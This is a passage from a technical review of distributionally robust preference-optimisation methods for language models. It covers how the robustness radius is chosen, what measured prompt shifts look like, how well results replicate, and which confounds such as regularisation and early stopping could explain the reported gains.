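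The single-ball versions do not reliably do best against their own kind of shift, which suggests that all three balls act as general regularisers. With Qwen, the prompt ball helps most under the label shift, where it adds 2.1 points to DPO's accuracy and the label ball adds 0.4. The three versions are almost level under the group shift. With Llama, the label ball is the best of the three under every shift. With Qwen under all three shifts, the group ball leaves the worst group slightly worse off than DPO does, even though it should help that group. The prompt ball adds over three points for the same group under those shifts.

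The shifts also fit the balls poorly. Jian and Yang searched group radii from 0.01 to 0.2 and label radii from 0.001 to 0.2. The change from the training shares to equal shares has a total variation of 0.317, so it lies outside even the largest group ball. DPO with Llama loses less than two points of accuracy under the label shift, so few judgements can have reversed, even though the shift sounds severe as described. The best of the eight continuations may often express both emotions and the worst neither, so that anger and fear give the same label. In the sensitivity test, the group radius had little effect, while the label radius helped at moderate values and did harm at large ones.

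### Flipped labels and general ability

In a second experiment, Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and tested on clean ones. They used Llama-3.2-1B with only the label ball, at radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. When the flips were random, rDPO did best, as expected, since it corrects for this kind of error, and TPO was mostly better than DPO. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones.

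Jian and Yang credit the penalty on large margins, which may reduce overconfidence. When the policy still ranks a flipped pair correctly, the pair has a negative margin on its recorded label, so the penalty doesn't reduce its influence on training. The penalty can only help later, by keeping the policy from becoming very confident in the flipped label.

The third experiment trains for one epoch on prompts from UltraFeedback. It uses the dataset's own categories as groups and uses ArmoRM to pick the best and worst of the model's answers. The scores below are for Open LLM Leaderboard v2, with a label radius of 0.01.

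| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | BBH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 51.3 | 8.1 | 35.6 | 23.2 | 31.6 | 20.0 |
| 1B, TPO | 53.0 | 8.3 | 35.9 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 3B, DPO | 61.5 | 21.4 | 45.2 | 28.0 | 37.5 | 31.2 |
| 3B, TPO | 63.6 | 20.1 | 45.9 | 28.3 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
| 8B, DPO | 75.4 | 19.5 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| 8B, TPO | 77.5 | 19.3 | 51.3 | 30.1 | 37.4 | 37.1 |

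TPO raises the IFEval score by about two points and barely changes the other scores. On the two larger models, the IFEval gain is just as large with the label radius set to zero, so the label ball doesn't explain it. On the 1B model, the average over the six benchmarks is 28.95 for Dr. DPO, 28.77 for TPO and 28.30 for DPO. None of these scores has an error bar. Using all three balls added about 15 minutes to the 1B model's training time on two H100 processors, mostly because of the prompt search.

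Xu and colleagues reported large gains for KLDPO on the same leaderboard. Jian and Yang's 8B model comes close to those KLDPO scores on IFEval and MATH after ordinary DPO. Jian and Yang trained for one epoch instead of two, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and on different prompts. Gentler settings alone seem able to prevent most of the damage that KLDPO prevented.

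## How the radius is chosen

Jian and Yang give TPO three separate radii, and a developer has to choose a value for each. A radius can allow for sampling error in the dataset, or it can prepare the model for a different population. Sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the difference between two populations doesn't, so the two purposes call for different values.

In the maternal health experiment of Kim and colleagues, the label probability $q$ is the share of GPT-4o-mini's ten votes that went to the first reward function. With $m$ votes, this share has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. DPO-PRO's radius $\rho$ lets $q$ move by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, so a radius of $1/m$ allows exactly one standard error. The experiment used a radius of 0.1, which is one standard error for ten votes. A 95% confidence interval would need a radius of about 0.38 with ten votes, or 0.004 with 1,000.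 However, extra votes only make the estimate of GPT-4o-mini's label probability more precise. They don't reduce any gap between its choices and those of health workers, so a radius that covers this gap must not shrink as votes are added.

### Radii that shrink with the data

For a small chi-square ball around $n$ pairs, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation. The usual 95% confidence interval for the population's mean loss extends 1.96 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt n$ on either side. The two upper limits coincide when

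$$\rho = \frac{1.96^2}{n} \approx \frac{3.84}{n}.$$

The number 3.84 is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) uses this quantile to set the radius of divergence balls in general. The KL radius is half the chi-square radius, because the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence for small shifts.

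With 10,000 pairs, the chi-square radius is 0.00038. If German cooks supplied 5% of the comparisons, their share can rise to at most 5.4% within the ball. This covers random variation in who answered, but gives almost no protection if the firm opens in Germany.

The ball around the dataset contains only reweightings of the recorded pairs, so it doesn't contain the population. The guarantee covers only the loss. With the stated confidence, the worst-case loss in the ball is at least the population's loss. This holds only for a policy fixed in advance. A trained policy depends on the data, so the bound has to hold for all possible policies at once, which requires a larger quantile. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees* describes the increase as relatively small at high confidence levels, but its proof requires the set of possible loss functions to satisfy the Donsker condition, which limits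 how complex the set can be. The losses of a language model with billions of parameters are unlikely to satisfy this condition without further restrictions.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes another rule, which requires the ball to contain at least one distribution for which training would give the same parameters as the true population. Blanchet and colleagues have applied this rule to optimal-transport balls. A chi-square ball must be large enough to include the smallest reweighting of the dataset that makes the average gradient zero at the true parameters. With $d$ parameters and many more pairs than parameters, the 95% radius is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, divided by $n$. For ten parameters, this is $18.3/n$. A language model usually has far more parameters than there are pairs, so generally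 no reweighting can make the average gradient zero at the true parameters.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* recommends choosing the radius by the size of the uncertainty because cross-validation may take a lot of computation. That is a serious drawback here, since each radius tried requires another training run. Cross-validation on the original dataset also tests the radius only for the first purpose, because every held-out part comes from the same population.

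### The cost of containing the population

A Wasserstein ball can contain the population because it includes distributions with examples outside the dataset. The older method was to choose a radius large enough to ensure that it does, which takes a very large ball in high dimensions. The reason, cited in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), is that if the population has a smooth density in $d$ dimensions, the average distance between it and a sample of $n$ points shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$.

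The smallest GPT-2 model represents each token with 768 numbers. At $d = 768$, increasing the dataset from 10,000 pairs to a million would reduce the containing radius by 0.6%, and halving the radius would take about $10^{231}$ times as much data. Real text probably varies in far fewer directions. But even at $d = 20$, the same increase to a million pairs reduces the radius by only a fifth, whereas a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall by nine tenths.

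A developer who only wants a confidence bound on the loss can use a much smaller ball because, as *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out, the ball doesn't have to contain the population. For f-divergences, the paper credits Duchi and colleagues with showing that the margin between the worst-case loss and the average loss can then shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension. It adds that the slower Wasserstein rate doesn't by itself prove that the method is too cautious.

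Another approach is to change the distance so that containing the population becomes cheaper. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) uses a distance tied to the losses of the decisions under consideration. Two distributions are close if every available policy has a similar average loss under both. Let $R(\theta)$ be the population's loss, $\hat R(\theta)$ the average loss on the data, $\hat\theta$ the robust solution and $\theta^\star$ the best policy for the population. If a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains the population, then

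$$R(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \max_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z;\hat\theta)] \;\le\; \max_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z;\theta^\star)] \;\le\; \hat R(\theta^\star) + \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because the population lies in the ball, the second because $\hat\theta$ minimises the worst-case loss, and the third because no distribution in the ball can raise a policy's average loss by more than $\varepsilon$. The excess loss is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ plus the sampling error for the single policy $\theta^\star$. If the radius is set for sampling error, the excess loss shrinks as fast as under ordinary training, up to logarithmic factors. For a shift to new users, $\varepsilon$ has to stay as large as the rise in loss that the shift causes, and more data doesn't improve the bound.

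Sahu and Wells similarly claim that DRO-REBEL's robustness "carries no statistical efficiency cost". Their fast rate measures the distance between the policy fitted to the data and the policy that would be optimal for the same ball with unlimited data. It doesn't measure how far that optimal policy is from the best one for real users. For example, if 70% of people prefer the first answer in a pair, DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 leads to a probability of 0.555. More data brings the policy closer to 0.555, which is the wrong value if no shift occurs.

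The approximation behind W-REBEL also requires a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$. In more than two dimensions, this soon becomes smaller than the radius needed to contain even the original population as $n$ grows. A developer must therefore choose either a radius large enough to contain a given distribution or one small enough to justify the algorithm. The experiments in the main text of Sahu and Wells compare training methods at fixed radii and don't test this trade-off.

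### A radius from a known shift

Suppose that German cooks supply 5% of the comparisons now, and that the firm expects them to be half of its users next year. If the comparisons within each group stay the same, the change has an exact distance. Its total variation is $0.50 - 0.05 = 0.45$. The KL divergence is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.05} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.95} \approx 0.83,$$

and the chi-square divergence is $0.45^2/(0.05\times0.95) \approx 4.26$.

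| Change in a group's share | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5% to 20% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.83 | 4.26 |
| 1% to 50% | 0.49 | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0% to 50% | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |

A chi-square radius of 4.26 is about 11,000 times the sampling radius for 10,000 pairs. The sampling rule would give a radius this large only for a dataset of less than one pair. In the last row, no finite KL or chi-square radius is large enough, and in practice a total-variation ball can't add German pairs either.

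These are the smallest radii that contain the change, but each ball also contains many distributions that nobody expects. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a single pair can take 45% of the weight under the total-variation ball, about 13% under the KL ball and about 2% under the chi-square ball. If the hardest pair is a misclick, covering the same German expansion therefore does the least harm under chi-square. A ball around the group shares alone, as in TPO, avoids the problem.

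For label shift, the required radius can be too large to be useful. If 90% of American cooks and 30% of German cooks prefer the recipe in cups, 70% of German cooks would disagree with an American's recorded choice of cups. TPO would need a label radius of 0.7 to cover this, but its best margin is already zero at 0.5. For a known label shift this large, naming the country in the prompt works better.

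### Measured shifts in prompts

Few developers know next year's user shares, so measurements of past shifts would help them choose a radius. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their data. They took the first message of each English conversation between April 2023 and May 2024 and split the messages by period, user group and region. They grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.

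Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score. MAUVE embeds the texts, divides the embedding space into cells and compares how often texts from each sample fall in each cell. A score of 1 means that the samples match, and lower scores mean a larger shift. To test how well trained models perform under a shift, they fine-tuned three open models on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with those of an "oracle" model, fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test.

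| Comparison | Average MAUVE | Oracle preferred | Shifted model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Different regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The shift grows with the time between training and testing, and so does the loss in quality. A developer who plans to keep a model in service for a year therefore needs a larger radius than one who retrains every month. The MAUVE score also varies widely across pairs of periods, with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

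MAUVE scores don't convert directly into a radius, but a developer could use the same cells to compute total variation or chi-square from the share of prompts in each. Grouping prompts into cells can only lower an f-divergence, because it hides differences within each cell, so the divergence between the true cell shares would be a lower bound on the radius. Small samples tend to raise the estimate. With 100 cells of similar size and two samples of 1,000 prompts, chance alone produces a chi-square divergence of about 0.2, twice the radius that Jin and colleagues chose for the chi-square version of DRTO. A developer could measure this effect and allow for it by comparing random samples, as Seegmiller and Preum did.

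The table also gives a reason not to treat distance as a measure of harm. User groups differ slightly less than time periods by MAUVE, yet the models do far worse when the user group changes. The test design may explain part of this gap. In the test over time, the oracle's training period includes all of the other model's, so the two are trained on similar prompts. In the other tests, the oracle is trained only on prompts from the new group or region. Seegmiller and Preum also found that heavy users send many copies of the same template, so the oracle may have been trained on prompts very similar to its test prompts.

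The region scores may also be unreliable. One of the examples from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover English prompts, and a few heavy users could account for much of a region's traffic. All the models were trained on written answers rather than comparisons, so the study measures prompt shift but not label shift.

Survey data can give a first estimate of the radius for labels. GlobalOpinionQA, which Ramesh and colleagues used to train their group-robust method, covers the same questions in many countries. The total variation between two countries' answers to each question would show how large the label radius has to be. People may differ more, or less, in their opinions on survey questions than in their judgements of a chatbot's answers, so a developer would still need to check the estimate against some comparisons of real chatbot answers.

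### What the published methods used

No method in the table uses a radius derived from a measured shift. The last column gives the largest share that a group making up 5% of the data could reach within a ball around the full dataset.

| Method | Values tried | How one value was picked | Picked on shifted test data? | Largest share for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ρ from 0.1 to 1 | Best test scores | Yes | 25% at ρ = 0.2 |
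| KLDPO | τ from 0.005 to 5 | Several values reported | Left to the reader | Depends on the losses |
| WDPO | ρₒ from 0.005 to 100 | Several values reported | Left to the reader | 5% |
| Dr. DPO | β′ = 1 in the main experiment | Default | No | Depends on the losses |
| DPO-PRO | ρ from 0.008 to 0.3 | Several values reported | Left to the reader | 5% |
| DRTO | KL 0.01, chi-square 0.1 | One value reported for each | No comparison reported | 8% and 12% |
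| TPO | Group ρ from 0.01 to 0.2, prompt ρ from 0.0001 to 0.01, label ρ from 0.001 to 0.2 | Best accuracy on validation data | No | 25% at group ρ = 0.2 |

When a paper reports results for several radii on the same test, quoting the best result amounts to choosing the radius on that test. The ordinary method usually has one result in the table, so the robust method has several chances to beat it by luck.

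Jian and Yang choose the radius using separate validation data that contain no shift. Robustness normally reduces performance somewhat on the original distribution, so choosing the radius by accuracy on that distribution should favour a value near zero, unless the robust objective also reduces overfitting. If it does, the search finds the radius that best prevents overfitting, which may not be the one that best protects against a shift.

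In the DPO results of Mandal and colleagues, the best radius depends on the evaluation data. With Gemma, it is 1.0 on unshifted held-out data from the training collection, 0.8 on HHH Alignment and 0.4 on MT Bench. On HHH Alignment, a radius of 1.0 scores about six points lower than 0.8. A radius tuned on one kind of shift could also be wrong for another.

### Temperatures and minibatches

It is hard to tell from a reported temperature which shifts a method covers, because the matching radius changes with the losses, as it did for the batch of four pairs. For example, a developer might want German pairs to have half the total weight when they make up 5% of the data and have a loss of 1.5, compared with 0.2 for the other pairs. The required temperature solves $0.05\,e^{1.3/\tau} = 0.95$, which gives $\tau \approx 0.44$ and a KL radius of 0.83. If the gap between the losses halves to 0.65 as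 the policy learns German preferences, the German share of the weight at the same temperature falls to 19% and the matching radius falls to 0.12.

This may be what the developer wants, since a group that has caught up needs less extra weight. If the radius stayed at 0.83, training would keep upweighting the hardest pairs, which might eventually be mostly misclicks. But a developer who uses a fixed temperature can't claim that the final policy is optimal for a ball of radius 0.83. The KL divergence of the weights at the end of training is easy to compute and would give readers a radius to compare with the shift they expect.

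Minibatches also change the set of shifts. Most methods that reweight pairs apply the radius within each batch, so a pair's effective weight is its average over the batches that contain it. For f-divergences, these average weights always lie within the intended radius of the full dataset, because the divergence of an average shift is at most the average divergence. But they can't produce every shift within that radius. In batches of $b$ pairs, no pair can receive more than $b$ times its ordinary weight.

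Many batches contain no examples from a small group, and reweighting can't add any. If Germans supply 5% of the data and each batch has 16 pairs, 44% of batches contain no German pair. A total-variation radius of 0.2 within each batch then raises the average German share to at most 16%, compared with 25% for a ball of the same radius around the whole dataset. Raising the average share to 50% takes a radius of about 0.8 within each batch, compared with 0.45 for the whole dataset, and in a batch with only one German pair, that pair then gets most of the weight. With two pairs per batch, the average German share can't exceed 10% at any radius.

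Larger batches reduce this problem, and so does collecting the losses from all processors before computing the weights. A developer who knows the groups can instead put more German pairs in each batch, or carry group weights over between steps as Ramesh and colleagues do.

### Tuning without data from the shift

A developer needs comparisons from the new users to tune a deployment radius directly. But the developer could also train on those comparisons, which may make the ball unnecessary. Without such data, the developer cannot tell whether a radius of 0.1 is better than 0.4.

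Choosing the radius should take less data than training a model because the radius is a single number, but the saving may be small. Suppose two policies rank 10% of the pairs differently and one is more accurate by two percentage points. With 200 German comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, too large to identify the better policy reliably. Reducing it to one point takes about 1,000 comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues trained with between 309 and 712 questions per country, so a sample large enough to tune the radius could be large enough to train on.

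Unlabelled prompts are more useful for this purpose because they cost almost nothing to collect. If 100 of the first 200 prompts after the launch come from Germany, the German share is about 50%, give or take seven percentage points. The developer can then reweight the training data so that Germans have half the weight, and centre the ball on the reweighted data. A total-variation radius of 0.07 on the group shares covers the remaining uncertainty, whereas a ball around the original data would need a radius of 0.45. Reweighting corrects only the mix of groups. If the Germans who write after the launch prefer different answers than the Germans in the dataset did, the developer can't learn this from the prompts alone.

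Before the German launch, a developer can simulate the shift with groups already in the data. For example, Indian comparisons could make up 5% of the training set and half of the test set. The developer trains at several radii, repeats the test with other countries, and keeps the radius that performs best on average. Each country keeps some comparisons in the training set, because reweighting can't restore a group that is missing. This method uses no German data, but it helps only if the shift at the German launch resembles the simulated ones.

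A developer can also compare finished policies over a range of radii instead of committing to one. The duals for KL and chi-square give the worst-case loss at any radius from a list of held-out losses, without further training. Suppose an ordinary policy has a mean loss of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.60, and a robust policy has a mean of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.40. For small chi-square balls, their worst-case losses are $0.50 + 0.60\sqrt\rho$ and $0.55 + 0.40\sqrt\rho$, which are equal at a radius of about 0.06. At that radius, a group with 5% of the data could grow to about 10%. The developer can then consider whether German cooks are likely to exceed a tenth of the firm's users, and a sales forecast is more useful for judging this than a benchmark.

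## What robustness the experiments show

The table compares each robust method with ordinary training of the same kind to see whether it protects the model against a shift. The baseline is REBEL for $\chi^2$-REBEL, RTO for DRTO, and DPO for the rest. Gains are in percentage points. Each row uses one setting or tuning rule for all its tests, because picking the best radius for every test would favour the robust method.

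| Method | Shift tested | Synthetic? | Model size | Gain under shift | Change without shift | Runs | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-variation DPO, ρ = 0.4 | Other public test sets | No | 2B | +3.3 on MT Bench, −0.7 on HHH | +1.3 | 5 | One calculation per batch |
| KLDPO | New mixture of reward scores | Yes | Up to 1B | Positive, charts only | Negative for emotions | No error bars | Reweighting only |
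| WDPO | New mixture of reward scores | Yes | Up to 1B | Positive, charts only | Negative for emotions | No error bars | Second gradient per step |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 40% of training labels flipped | Yes | 2.8B | +3.6 | +2.6 | No error bars | Reweighting only |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 30% or 60% of training labels switched | Yes | 3B | −2.7 or +1.0 | −3.4 | Not stated | Almost none |
| $\chi^2$-REBEL | Anthropic HH | No | 1B and 8B | +3.5 and +3.0 | – | Unclear | Short search per batch |
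| DRTO, chi-square | Reworded, translated or harder problems | Partly | 8B | +0.8 to +5.1 | −0.4 | 1 | 16% |
| TPO | Group shares, synonyms, new reward mixture | Yes | 0.5B to 3B | +1.1 to +5.2 | +0.1 to +5.3 | 3 | 15 minutes for a 1B model |

A robust method should beat ordinary training under a shift, and by more than it does without one. The first condition rules out a policy that learned nothing, whose performance would not drop when preferences change. The second rules out a method that is only a better optimiser, which might win by the same amount with or without a shift.

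TPO meets both conditions on the Qwen models of Jian and Yang but not on their Llama models, where its average gain across the four shifts is no larger than its gain without a shift. Total-variation DPO meets both conditions on MT Bench but does worse than DPO on HHH at the same radius. Dr. DPO already had a lead on the original labels and adds only one point to it. DPO-PRO does worse than DPO both with no labels switched and with 30% switched, though the gap is smaller at 30%.

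Model size doesn't explain the differences. TPO's average gain for the worst group falls from 4.7 to 3.3 points between the smaller and larger Qwen models, but rises from 0.5 to 4.7 between the Llama models. No model in the table has more than eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

### Later tests of KLDPO, WDPO and Dr. DPO

Several later papers reran these three methods as baselines. These are only partial replications because the models, data and settings also changed.

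| Method | Rerun by | Test | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Sahu and Wells | Anthropic HH, 1B and 8B models | +2.0 and +2.5 points |
| KLDPO | Wu, Qian and colleagues | Clean rankings; wrong answer first in all | +0.015 and −0.055 in Kendall's τ |
| WDPO | Sahu and Wells | Anthropic HH, 1B and 8B models | +1.4 and +1.3 points |
| WDPO | Jian and Yang | Mean of four shifts, Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | +1.4 and −0.8 points |
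| WDPO | Jian and Yang | Leaderboard average, Llama 1B | −0.3 points |
| Dr. DPO | Fujisawa and colleagues | 40% of labels flipped, 8B and 12B models | +2.6 and +1.8 points |
| Dr. DPO | Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini win rate, 0%, 30% and 60% switched | +1.1, +2.7 and −1.5 points |
| Dr. DPO | Jian and Yang | Mean of four shifts, Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | −0.6 and −3.4 points |
| Dr. DPO | Jian and Yang | Leaderboard average, Llama 1B | +0.7 points |

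Every group in the table was proposing a rival method, so it had little reason to tune the older ones well. The cases where an older method still beat DPO are therefore more convincing than those where it lost.

WDPO on Qwen most clearly shows the trade-off expected from DRO. It loses 2.0 points without a shift and gains 0.9 to 1.9 points under each of the four shifts. With three runs per method, the loss and three of the four gains exceed 2.5 standard errors. The worst group also gains 2.4 to 5.2 points under the shifts, although WDPO receives no group labels. On Llama, however, WDPO loses 1.2 points without a shift and does no better than DPO under any of the four.

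WDPO's leaderboard advantage also failed to replicate. In the original experiment, the 1B WDPO model scored one to four points higher than DPO on IFEval, but in the rerun it scored 47.9% against DPO's 51.3%. The original advantage may have depended on that experiment's harsher settings.

KLDPO kept its lead on Anthropic HH and on clean rankings, but fell behind DPO when a bad answer was ranked first. Dr. DPO did better than DPO in Fujisawa and colleagues' test with flipped labels, but worse when the population changed. This is expected, because Dr. DPO gives more weight to the pairs it already ranks correctly. Kim and colleagues' results are harder to use because it is unclear which way their code reweighted the pairs. Their results also depend on the judge, since Dr. DPO's differences from DPO shrink to −0.4, +0.9 and −0.4 points when measured by the reward model instead of GPT-4o-mini.

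Tuning also affected the noise comparison. Jian and Yang flipped up to 40% of the labels but capped rDPO's assumed flip rate at 20%. They also tuned every method on clean validation labels, which a developer with corrupted data may not have.

### Lessons from supervised learning

Researchers in supervised learning met similar problems several years earlier. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) asked whether training with an f-divergence ball selects a different classifier than training without one. They began with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

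All the wrong answers then have the same loss, so the worst distribution simply raises their total share. For a classifier with error rate $e$ and a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$, the worst error rate is

$$e + \sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)},$$

or 1 once the ball is large enough. At $\rho = 0.1$, an error rate of 10% becomes 19.5% and one of 20% becomes 32.6%. The worst-case rate rises with the ordinary rate, so the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors also has the lowest worst-case error, except in balls so large that the worst case is 1 for every classifier. Hu and colleagues extend the result to common training losses, provided that the classifier is flexible enough. Robust training may then change the classifier's confidence, but its decisions stay the same.

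Their argument also applies to preference pairs, even when losses do not reach zero. In the recipe example, KLDPO lowers the probability of cups from 95% to 81% but still ranks cups first. A policy that can fit every prompt separately would have the same pair accuracy under KLDPO as under DPO. If a ball that only reweights pairs improves accuracy, the improvement must therefore come from limited data, limited capacity or incomplete training. The result is less informative about generated answers, because a policy that chooses cups 81% of the time uses them in fewer recipes than one that chooses them 95% of the time.

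Hu and colleagues' remedy was to let only the shares of known groups vary. Suppose one policy misranks 5% of American pairs and 40% of German pairs, and another misranks 12% and 15%. If Germans make up 5% of the data, the overall error rates are 6.8% and 12.2%, so optimising over an f-divergence ball on single pairs never leads to choosing the second policy. If Germans become half of the users, the rates are 22.5% and 13.5%. Optimising over group shares can lead to choosing the second policy because it cannot reweight individual errors.

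Sagawa and colleagues found that, in large networks, Group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping as well as group labels. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM is ordinary training on the average loss.

Their argument is simplest for linear regression with more parameters than examples. The gradient for each example is a multiple of its feature vector, so gradient descent can only add combinations of these vectors to the starting parameters, whatever weights it uses. If the vectors are independent, exactly one such combination fits every example. Gradient descent therefore reaches the same solution under any weights, provided that the weights converge and every example keeps some weight. For logistic losses, the margins grow without limit, and the direction of the parameters approaches the same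 maximum-margin solution whatever the weights. Zhai and colleagues extend the argument to very wide neural networks. They also find that a small penalty on the parameters does not help if the model still fits almost all the training data.

DPO with one hard label per pair has the same kind of loss, so enough epochs could bring it close to this limit, but one epoch usually doesn't. In the Anthropic HH experiment of Wu and colleagues, DPO ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly after one epoch. Each wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average loss over all test pairs was at least 0.25. Each training pair is also new to the policy during a single epoch, so the training losses should be of similar size, and the weights can still influence what the policy learns.

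The one-epoch schedule therefore provides some of the early stopping that Group DRO needed, but it makes the benefit depend on how long training lasts. The four-epoch runs of Xu and colleagues are more vulnerable to this problem. REBEL is vulnerable for a different reason, since reweighting changes nothing once a policy matches every reward difference in a round and so has zero loss on every pair. The label balls of TPO and DPO-PRO avoid the problem when they set a finite target for the margin, because their effect then remains however long training lasts.

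In the TPO experiments, the group ball helped little even with early stopping. Across ten comparisons, the version with only this ball changed worst-group accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 points relative to DPO, averaging +0.3. The groups did not differ in their preferences, so there was less to gain than with groups of people who disagree.

### Other explanations for the gains

KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with high losses and Dr. DPO gives them less, yet both have beaten DPO on data without added noise. Both have also beaten it on the same leaderboard, in separate experiments. Each weighting may suit the setting where it won, but a simpler possibility is that DPO was poorly tuned and almost any change to its effective learning rate or regularisation would have helped.

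The TPO results give this explanation some support. Without a shift, DPO's accuracy falls from 86.9% with the smaller Qwen model to 78.6% with the larger one, and from 88.8% to 85.2% for the Llama models. Larger models should not be worse at ranking short emotional texts, although each model may have faced different pairs because the models themselves generated the candidate texts. Jian and Yang observe that, within each family, TPO gains most where DPO is weakest, and they call this a headroom effect. A fair comparison would use as many runs to tune DPO's learning rate, $\beta$ and training length as they used to tune TPO's settings.

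Much of DRTO's gain on the standard problems is available without DRO. Jin and colleagues also trained the Llama 3 model with DAPO and FlowRL, two recent reinforcement learning methods that do not use an ambiguity set. On GSM8K, DAPO beat RTO by 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 for chi-square DRTO. FlowRL had the highest score on GPQA, at 28.8%. Neither was better on every test, and DAPO fell two points below RTO on the Spanish problems. DRTO trained much faster, in about 12 hours compared with 36 for DAPO and 49 for FlowRL, so it may still be a good training method.

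Regularisation is the most likely alternative explanation for the results of WDPO, TPO and DPO-PRO, because all three penalise steep losses or large margins. The natural controls are DPO with label smoothing, weight decay or a higher $\beta$. For TPO's prompt ball, developers could also replace the worst-case change to the embedding with a random change of the same length. If the random change works as well, the benefit comes from training on noisy inputs rather than from searching for the worst direction.

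Robust losses change how fast a policy learns, so comparing policies after equal numbers of steps doesn't separate robustness from training progress. To test whether early stopping explains the result, researchers can save each policy at regular intervals and compare versions at the same KL divergence from the reference. If an earlier version of the DPO policy does as well as the robust policy under the shift, stopping DPO sooner would have been enough. Including the starting policy shows whether a method preserved performance by hardly changing the model.

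For methods that reweight pairs, shuffling the weights would be a particularly direct test of what causes a gain. This test computes the weights for each batch as usual, then assigns them to the pairs at random. Each update still concentrates on a few pairs, but the weights are no longer tied to the loss, so any gain that remains is not due to the worst-case distribution.

Most of the papers report too few runs for these comparisons. A standard deviation of one point between runs is common in the TPO results. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of one point with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a difference of two points takes about four.

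### Reward models and judges in place of people

Even a well-controlled gain on these tests would be measured on artificial populations. Several experiments create a new population by changing how a formula combines two reward scores. Jian and Yang also discard pairs with a score gap below 0.02, which removes many of the close calls on which real people seem most likely to differ. Randomly flipped labels are also unrealistic because every pair has the same chance of a flip, whereas German and American cooks, for example, would disagree about units of measurement but agree about whether old chicken is safe to eat.

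Models also supply many of the labels and evaluations. In the UltraFeedback experiment of Kim and colleagues, Eurus-7B defines the true preferences during training and then scores the trained model's answers. A higher score therefore means a closer fit to Eurus-7B's preferences, which people may not share. Kim and colleagues describe the dataset as human annotations, although the title of the paper that introduced it refers to "scaled AI feedback".

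The maternal health experiment is the closest to practical use, but it too relies on models. GPT-4o-mini both proposed and judged the candidate reward functions. The mothers' responses came from a simulation based on records from a January 2022 study, so the experiment doesn't show how real mothers would respond to the calls.

Two examples from this experiment show how hard the outputs are to judge. For the instruction to prioritise midday calls, DPO's function rewarded the slots from 10:30 to 12:30 and from 12:30 to 3:00, while DPO-PRO's rewarded only the later one. Kim and colleagues present the narrower reading as cautious, but it excludes noon. For an instruction to prefer young and elderly mothers, DPO's function also rewarded low education and low income, while DPO-PRO's also rewarded low education but not low income. Health workers' own account of which version they meant would be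 better evidence than another model's evaluation.

The TPO paper doesn't provide evidence from real use either. Jian and Yang describe it as foundational work that involves no deployment. A developer could get this evidence by randomly assigning users to either a policy trained with the robust loss or a tuned DPO policy, then comparing satisfaction by group.

Tests with human raters are possible, as Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, demonstrate for a related method. They apply a KL objective when choosing among finished answers, and leave the policy unchanged. Several people rate each candidate answer, and its robust value is

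$$V_b = -\frac1b \log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-b R_i}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is one person's rating and $b$ sets the aversion to low ratings. This is the worst average rating over reweightings of the raters, with a KL penalty in place of a fixed radius. At $b = 1$, an answer that four people rate 7 has a value of 7, while one with ratings of 10, 10, 10 and 2 has a value of 3.4, despite its higher mean.

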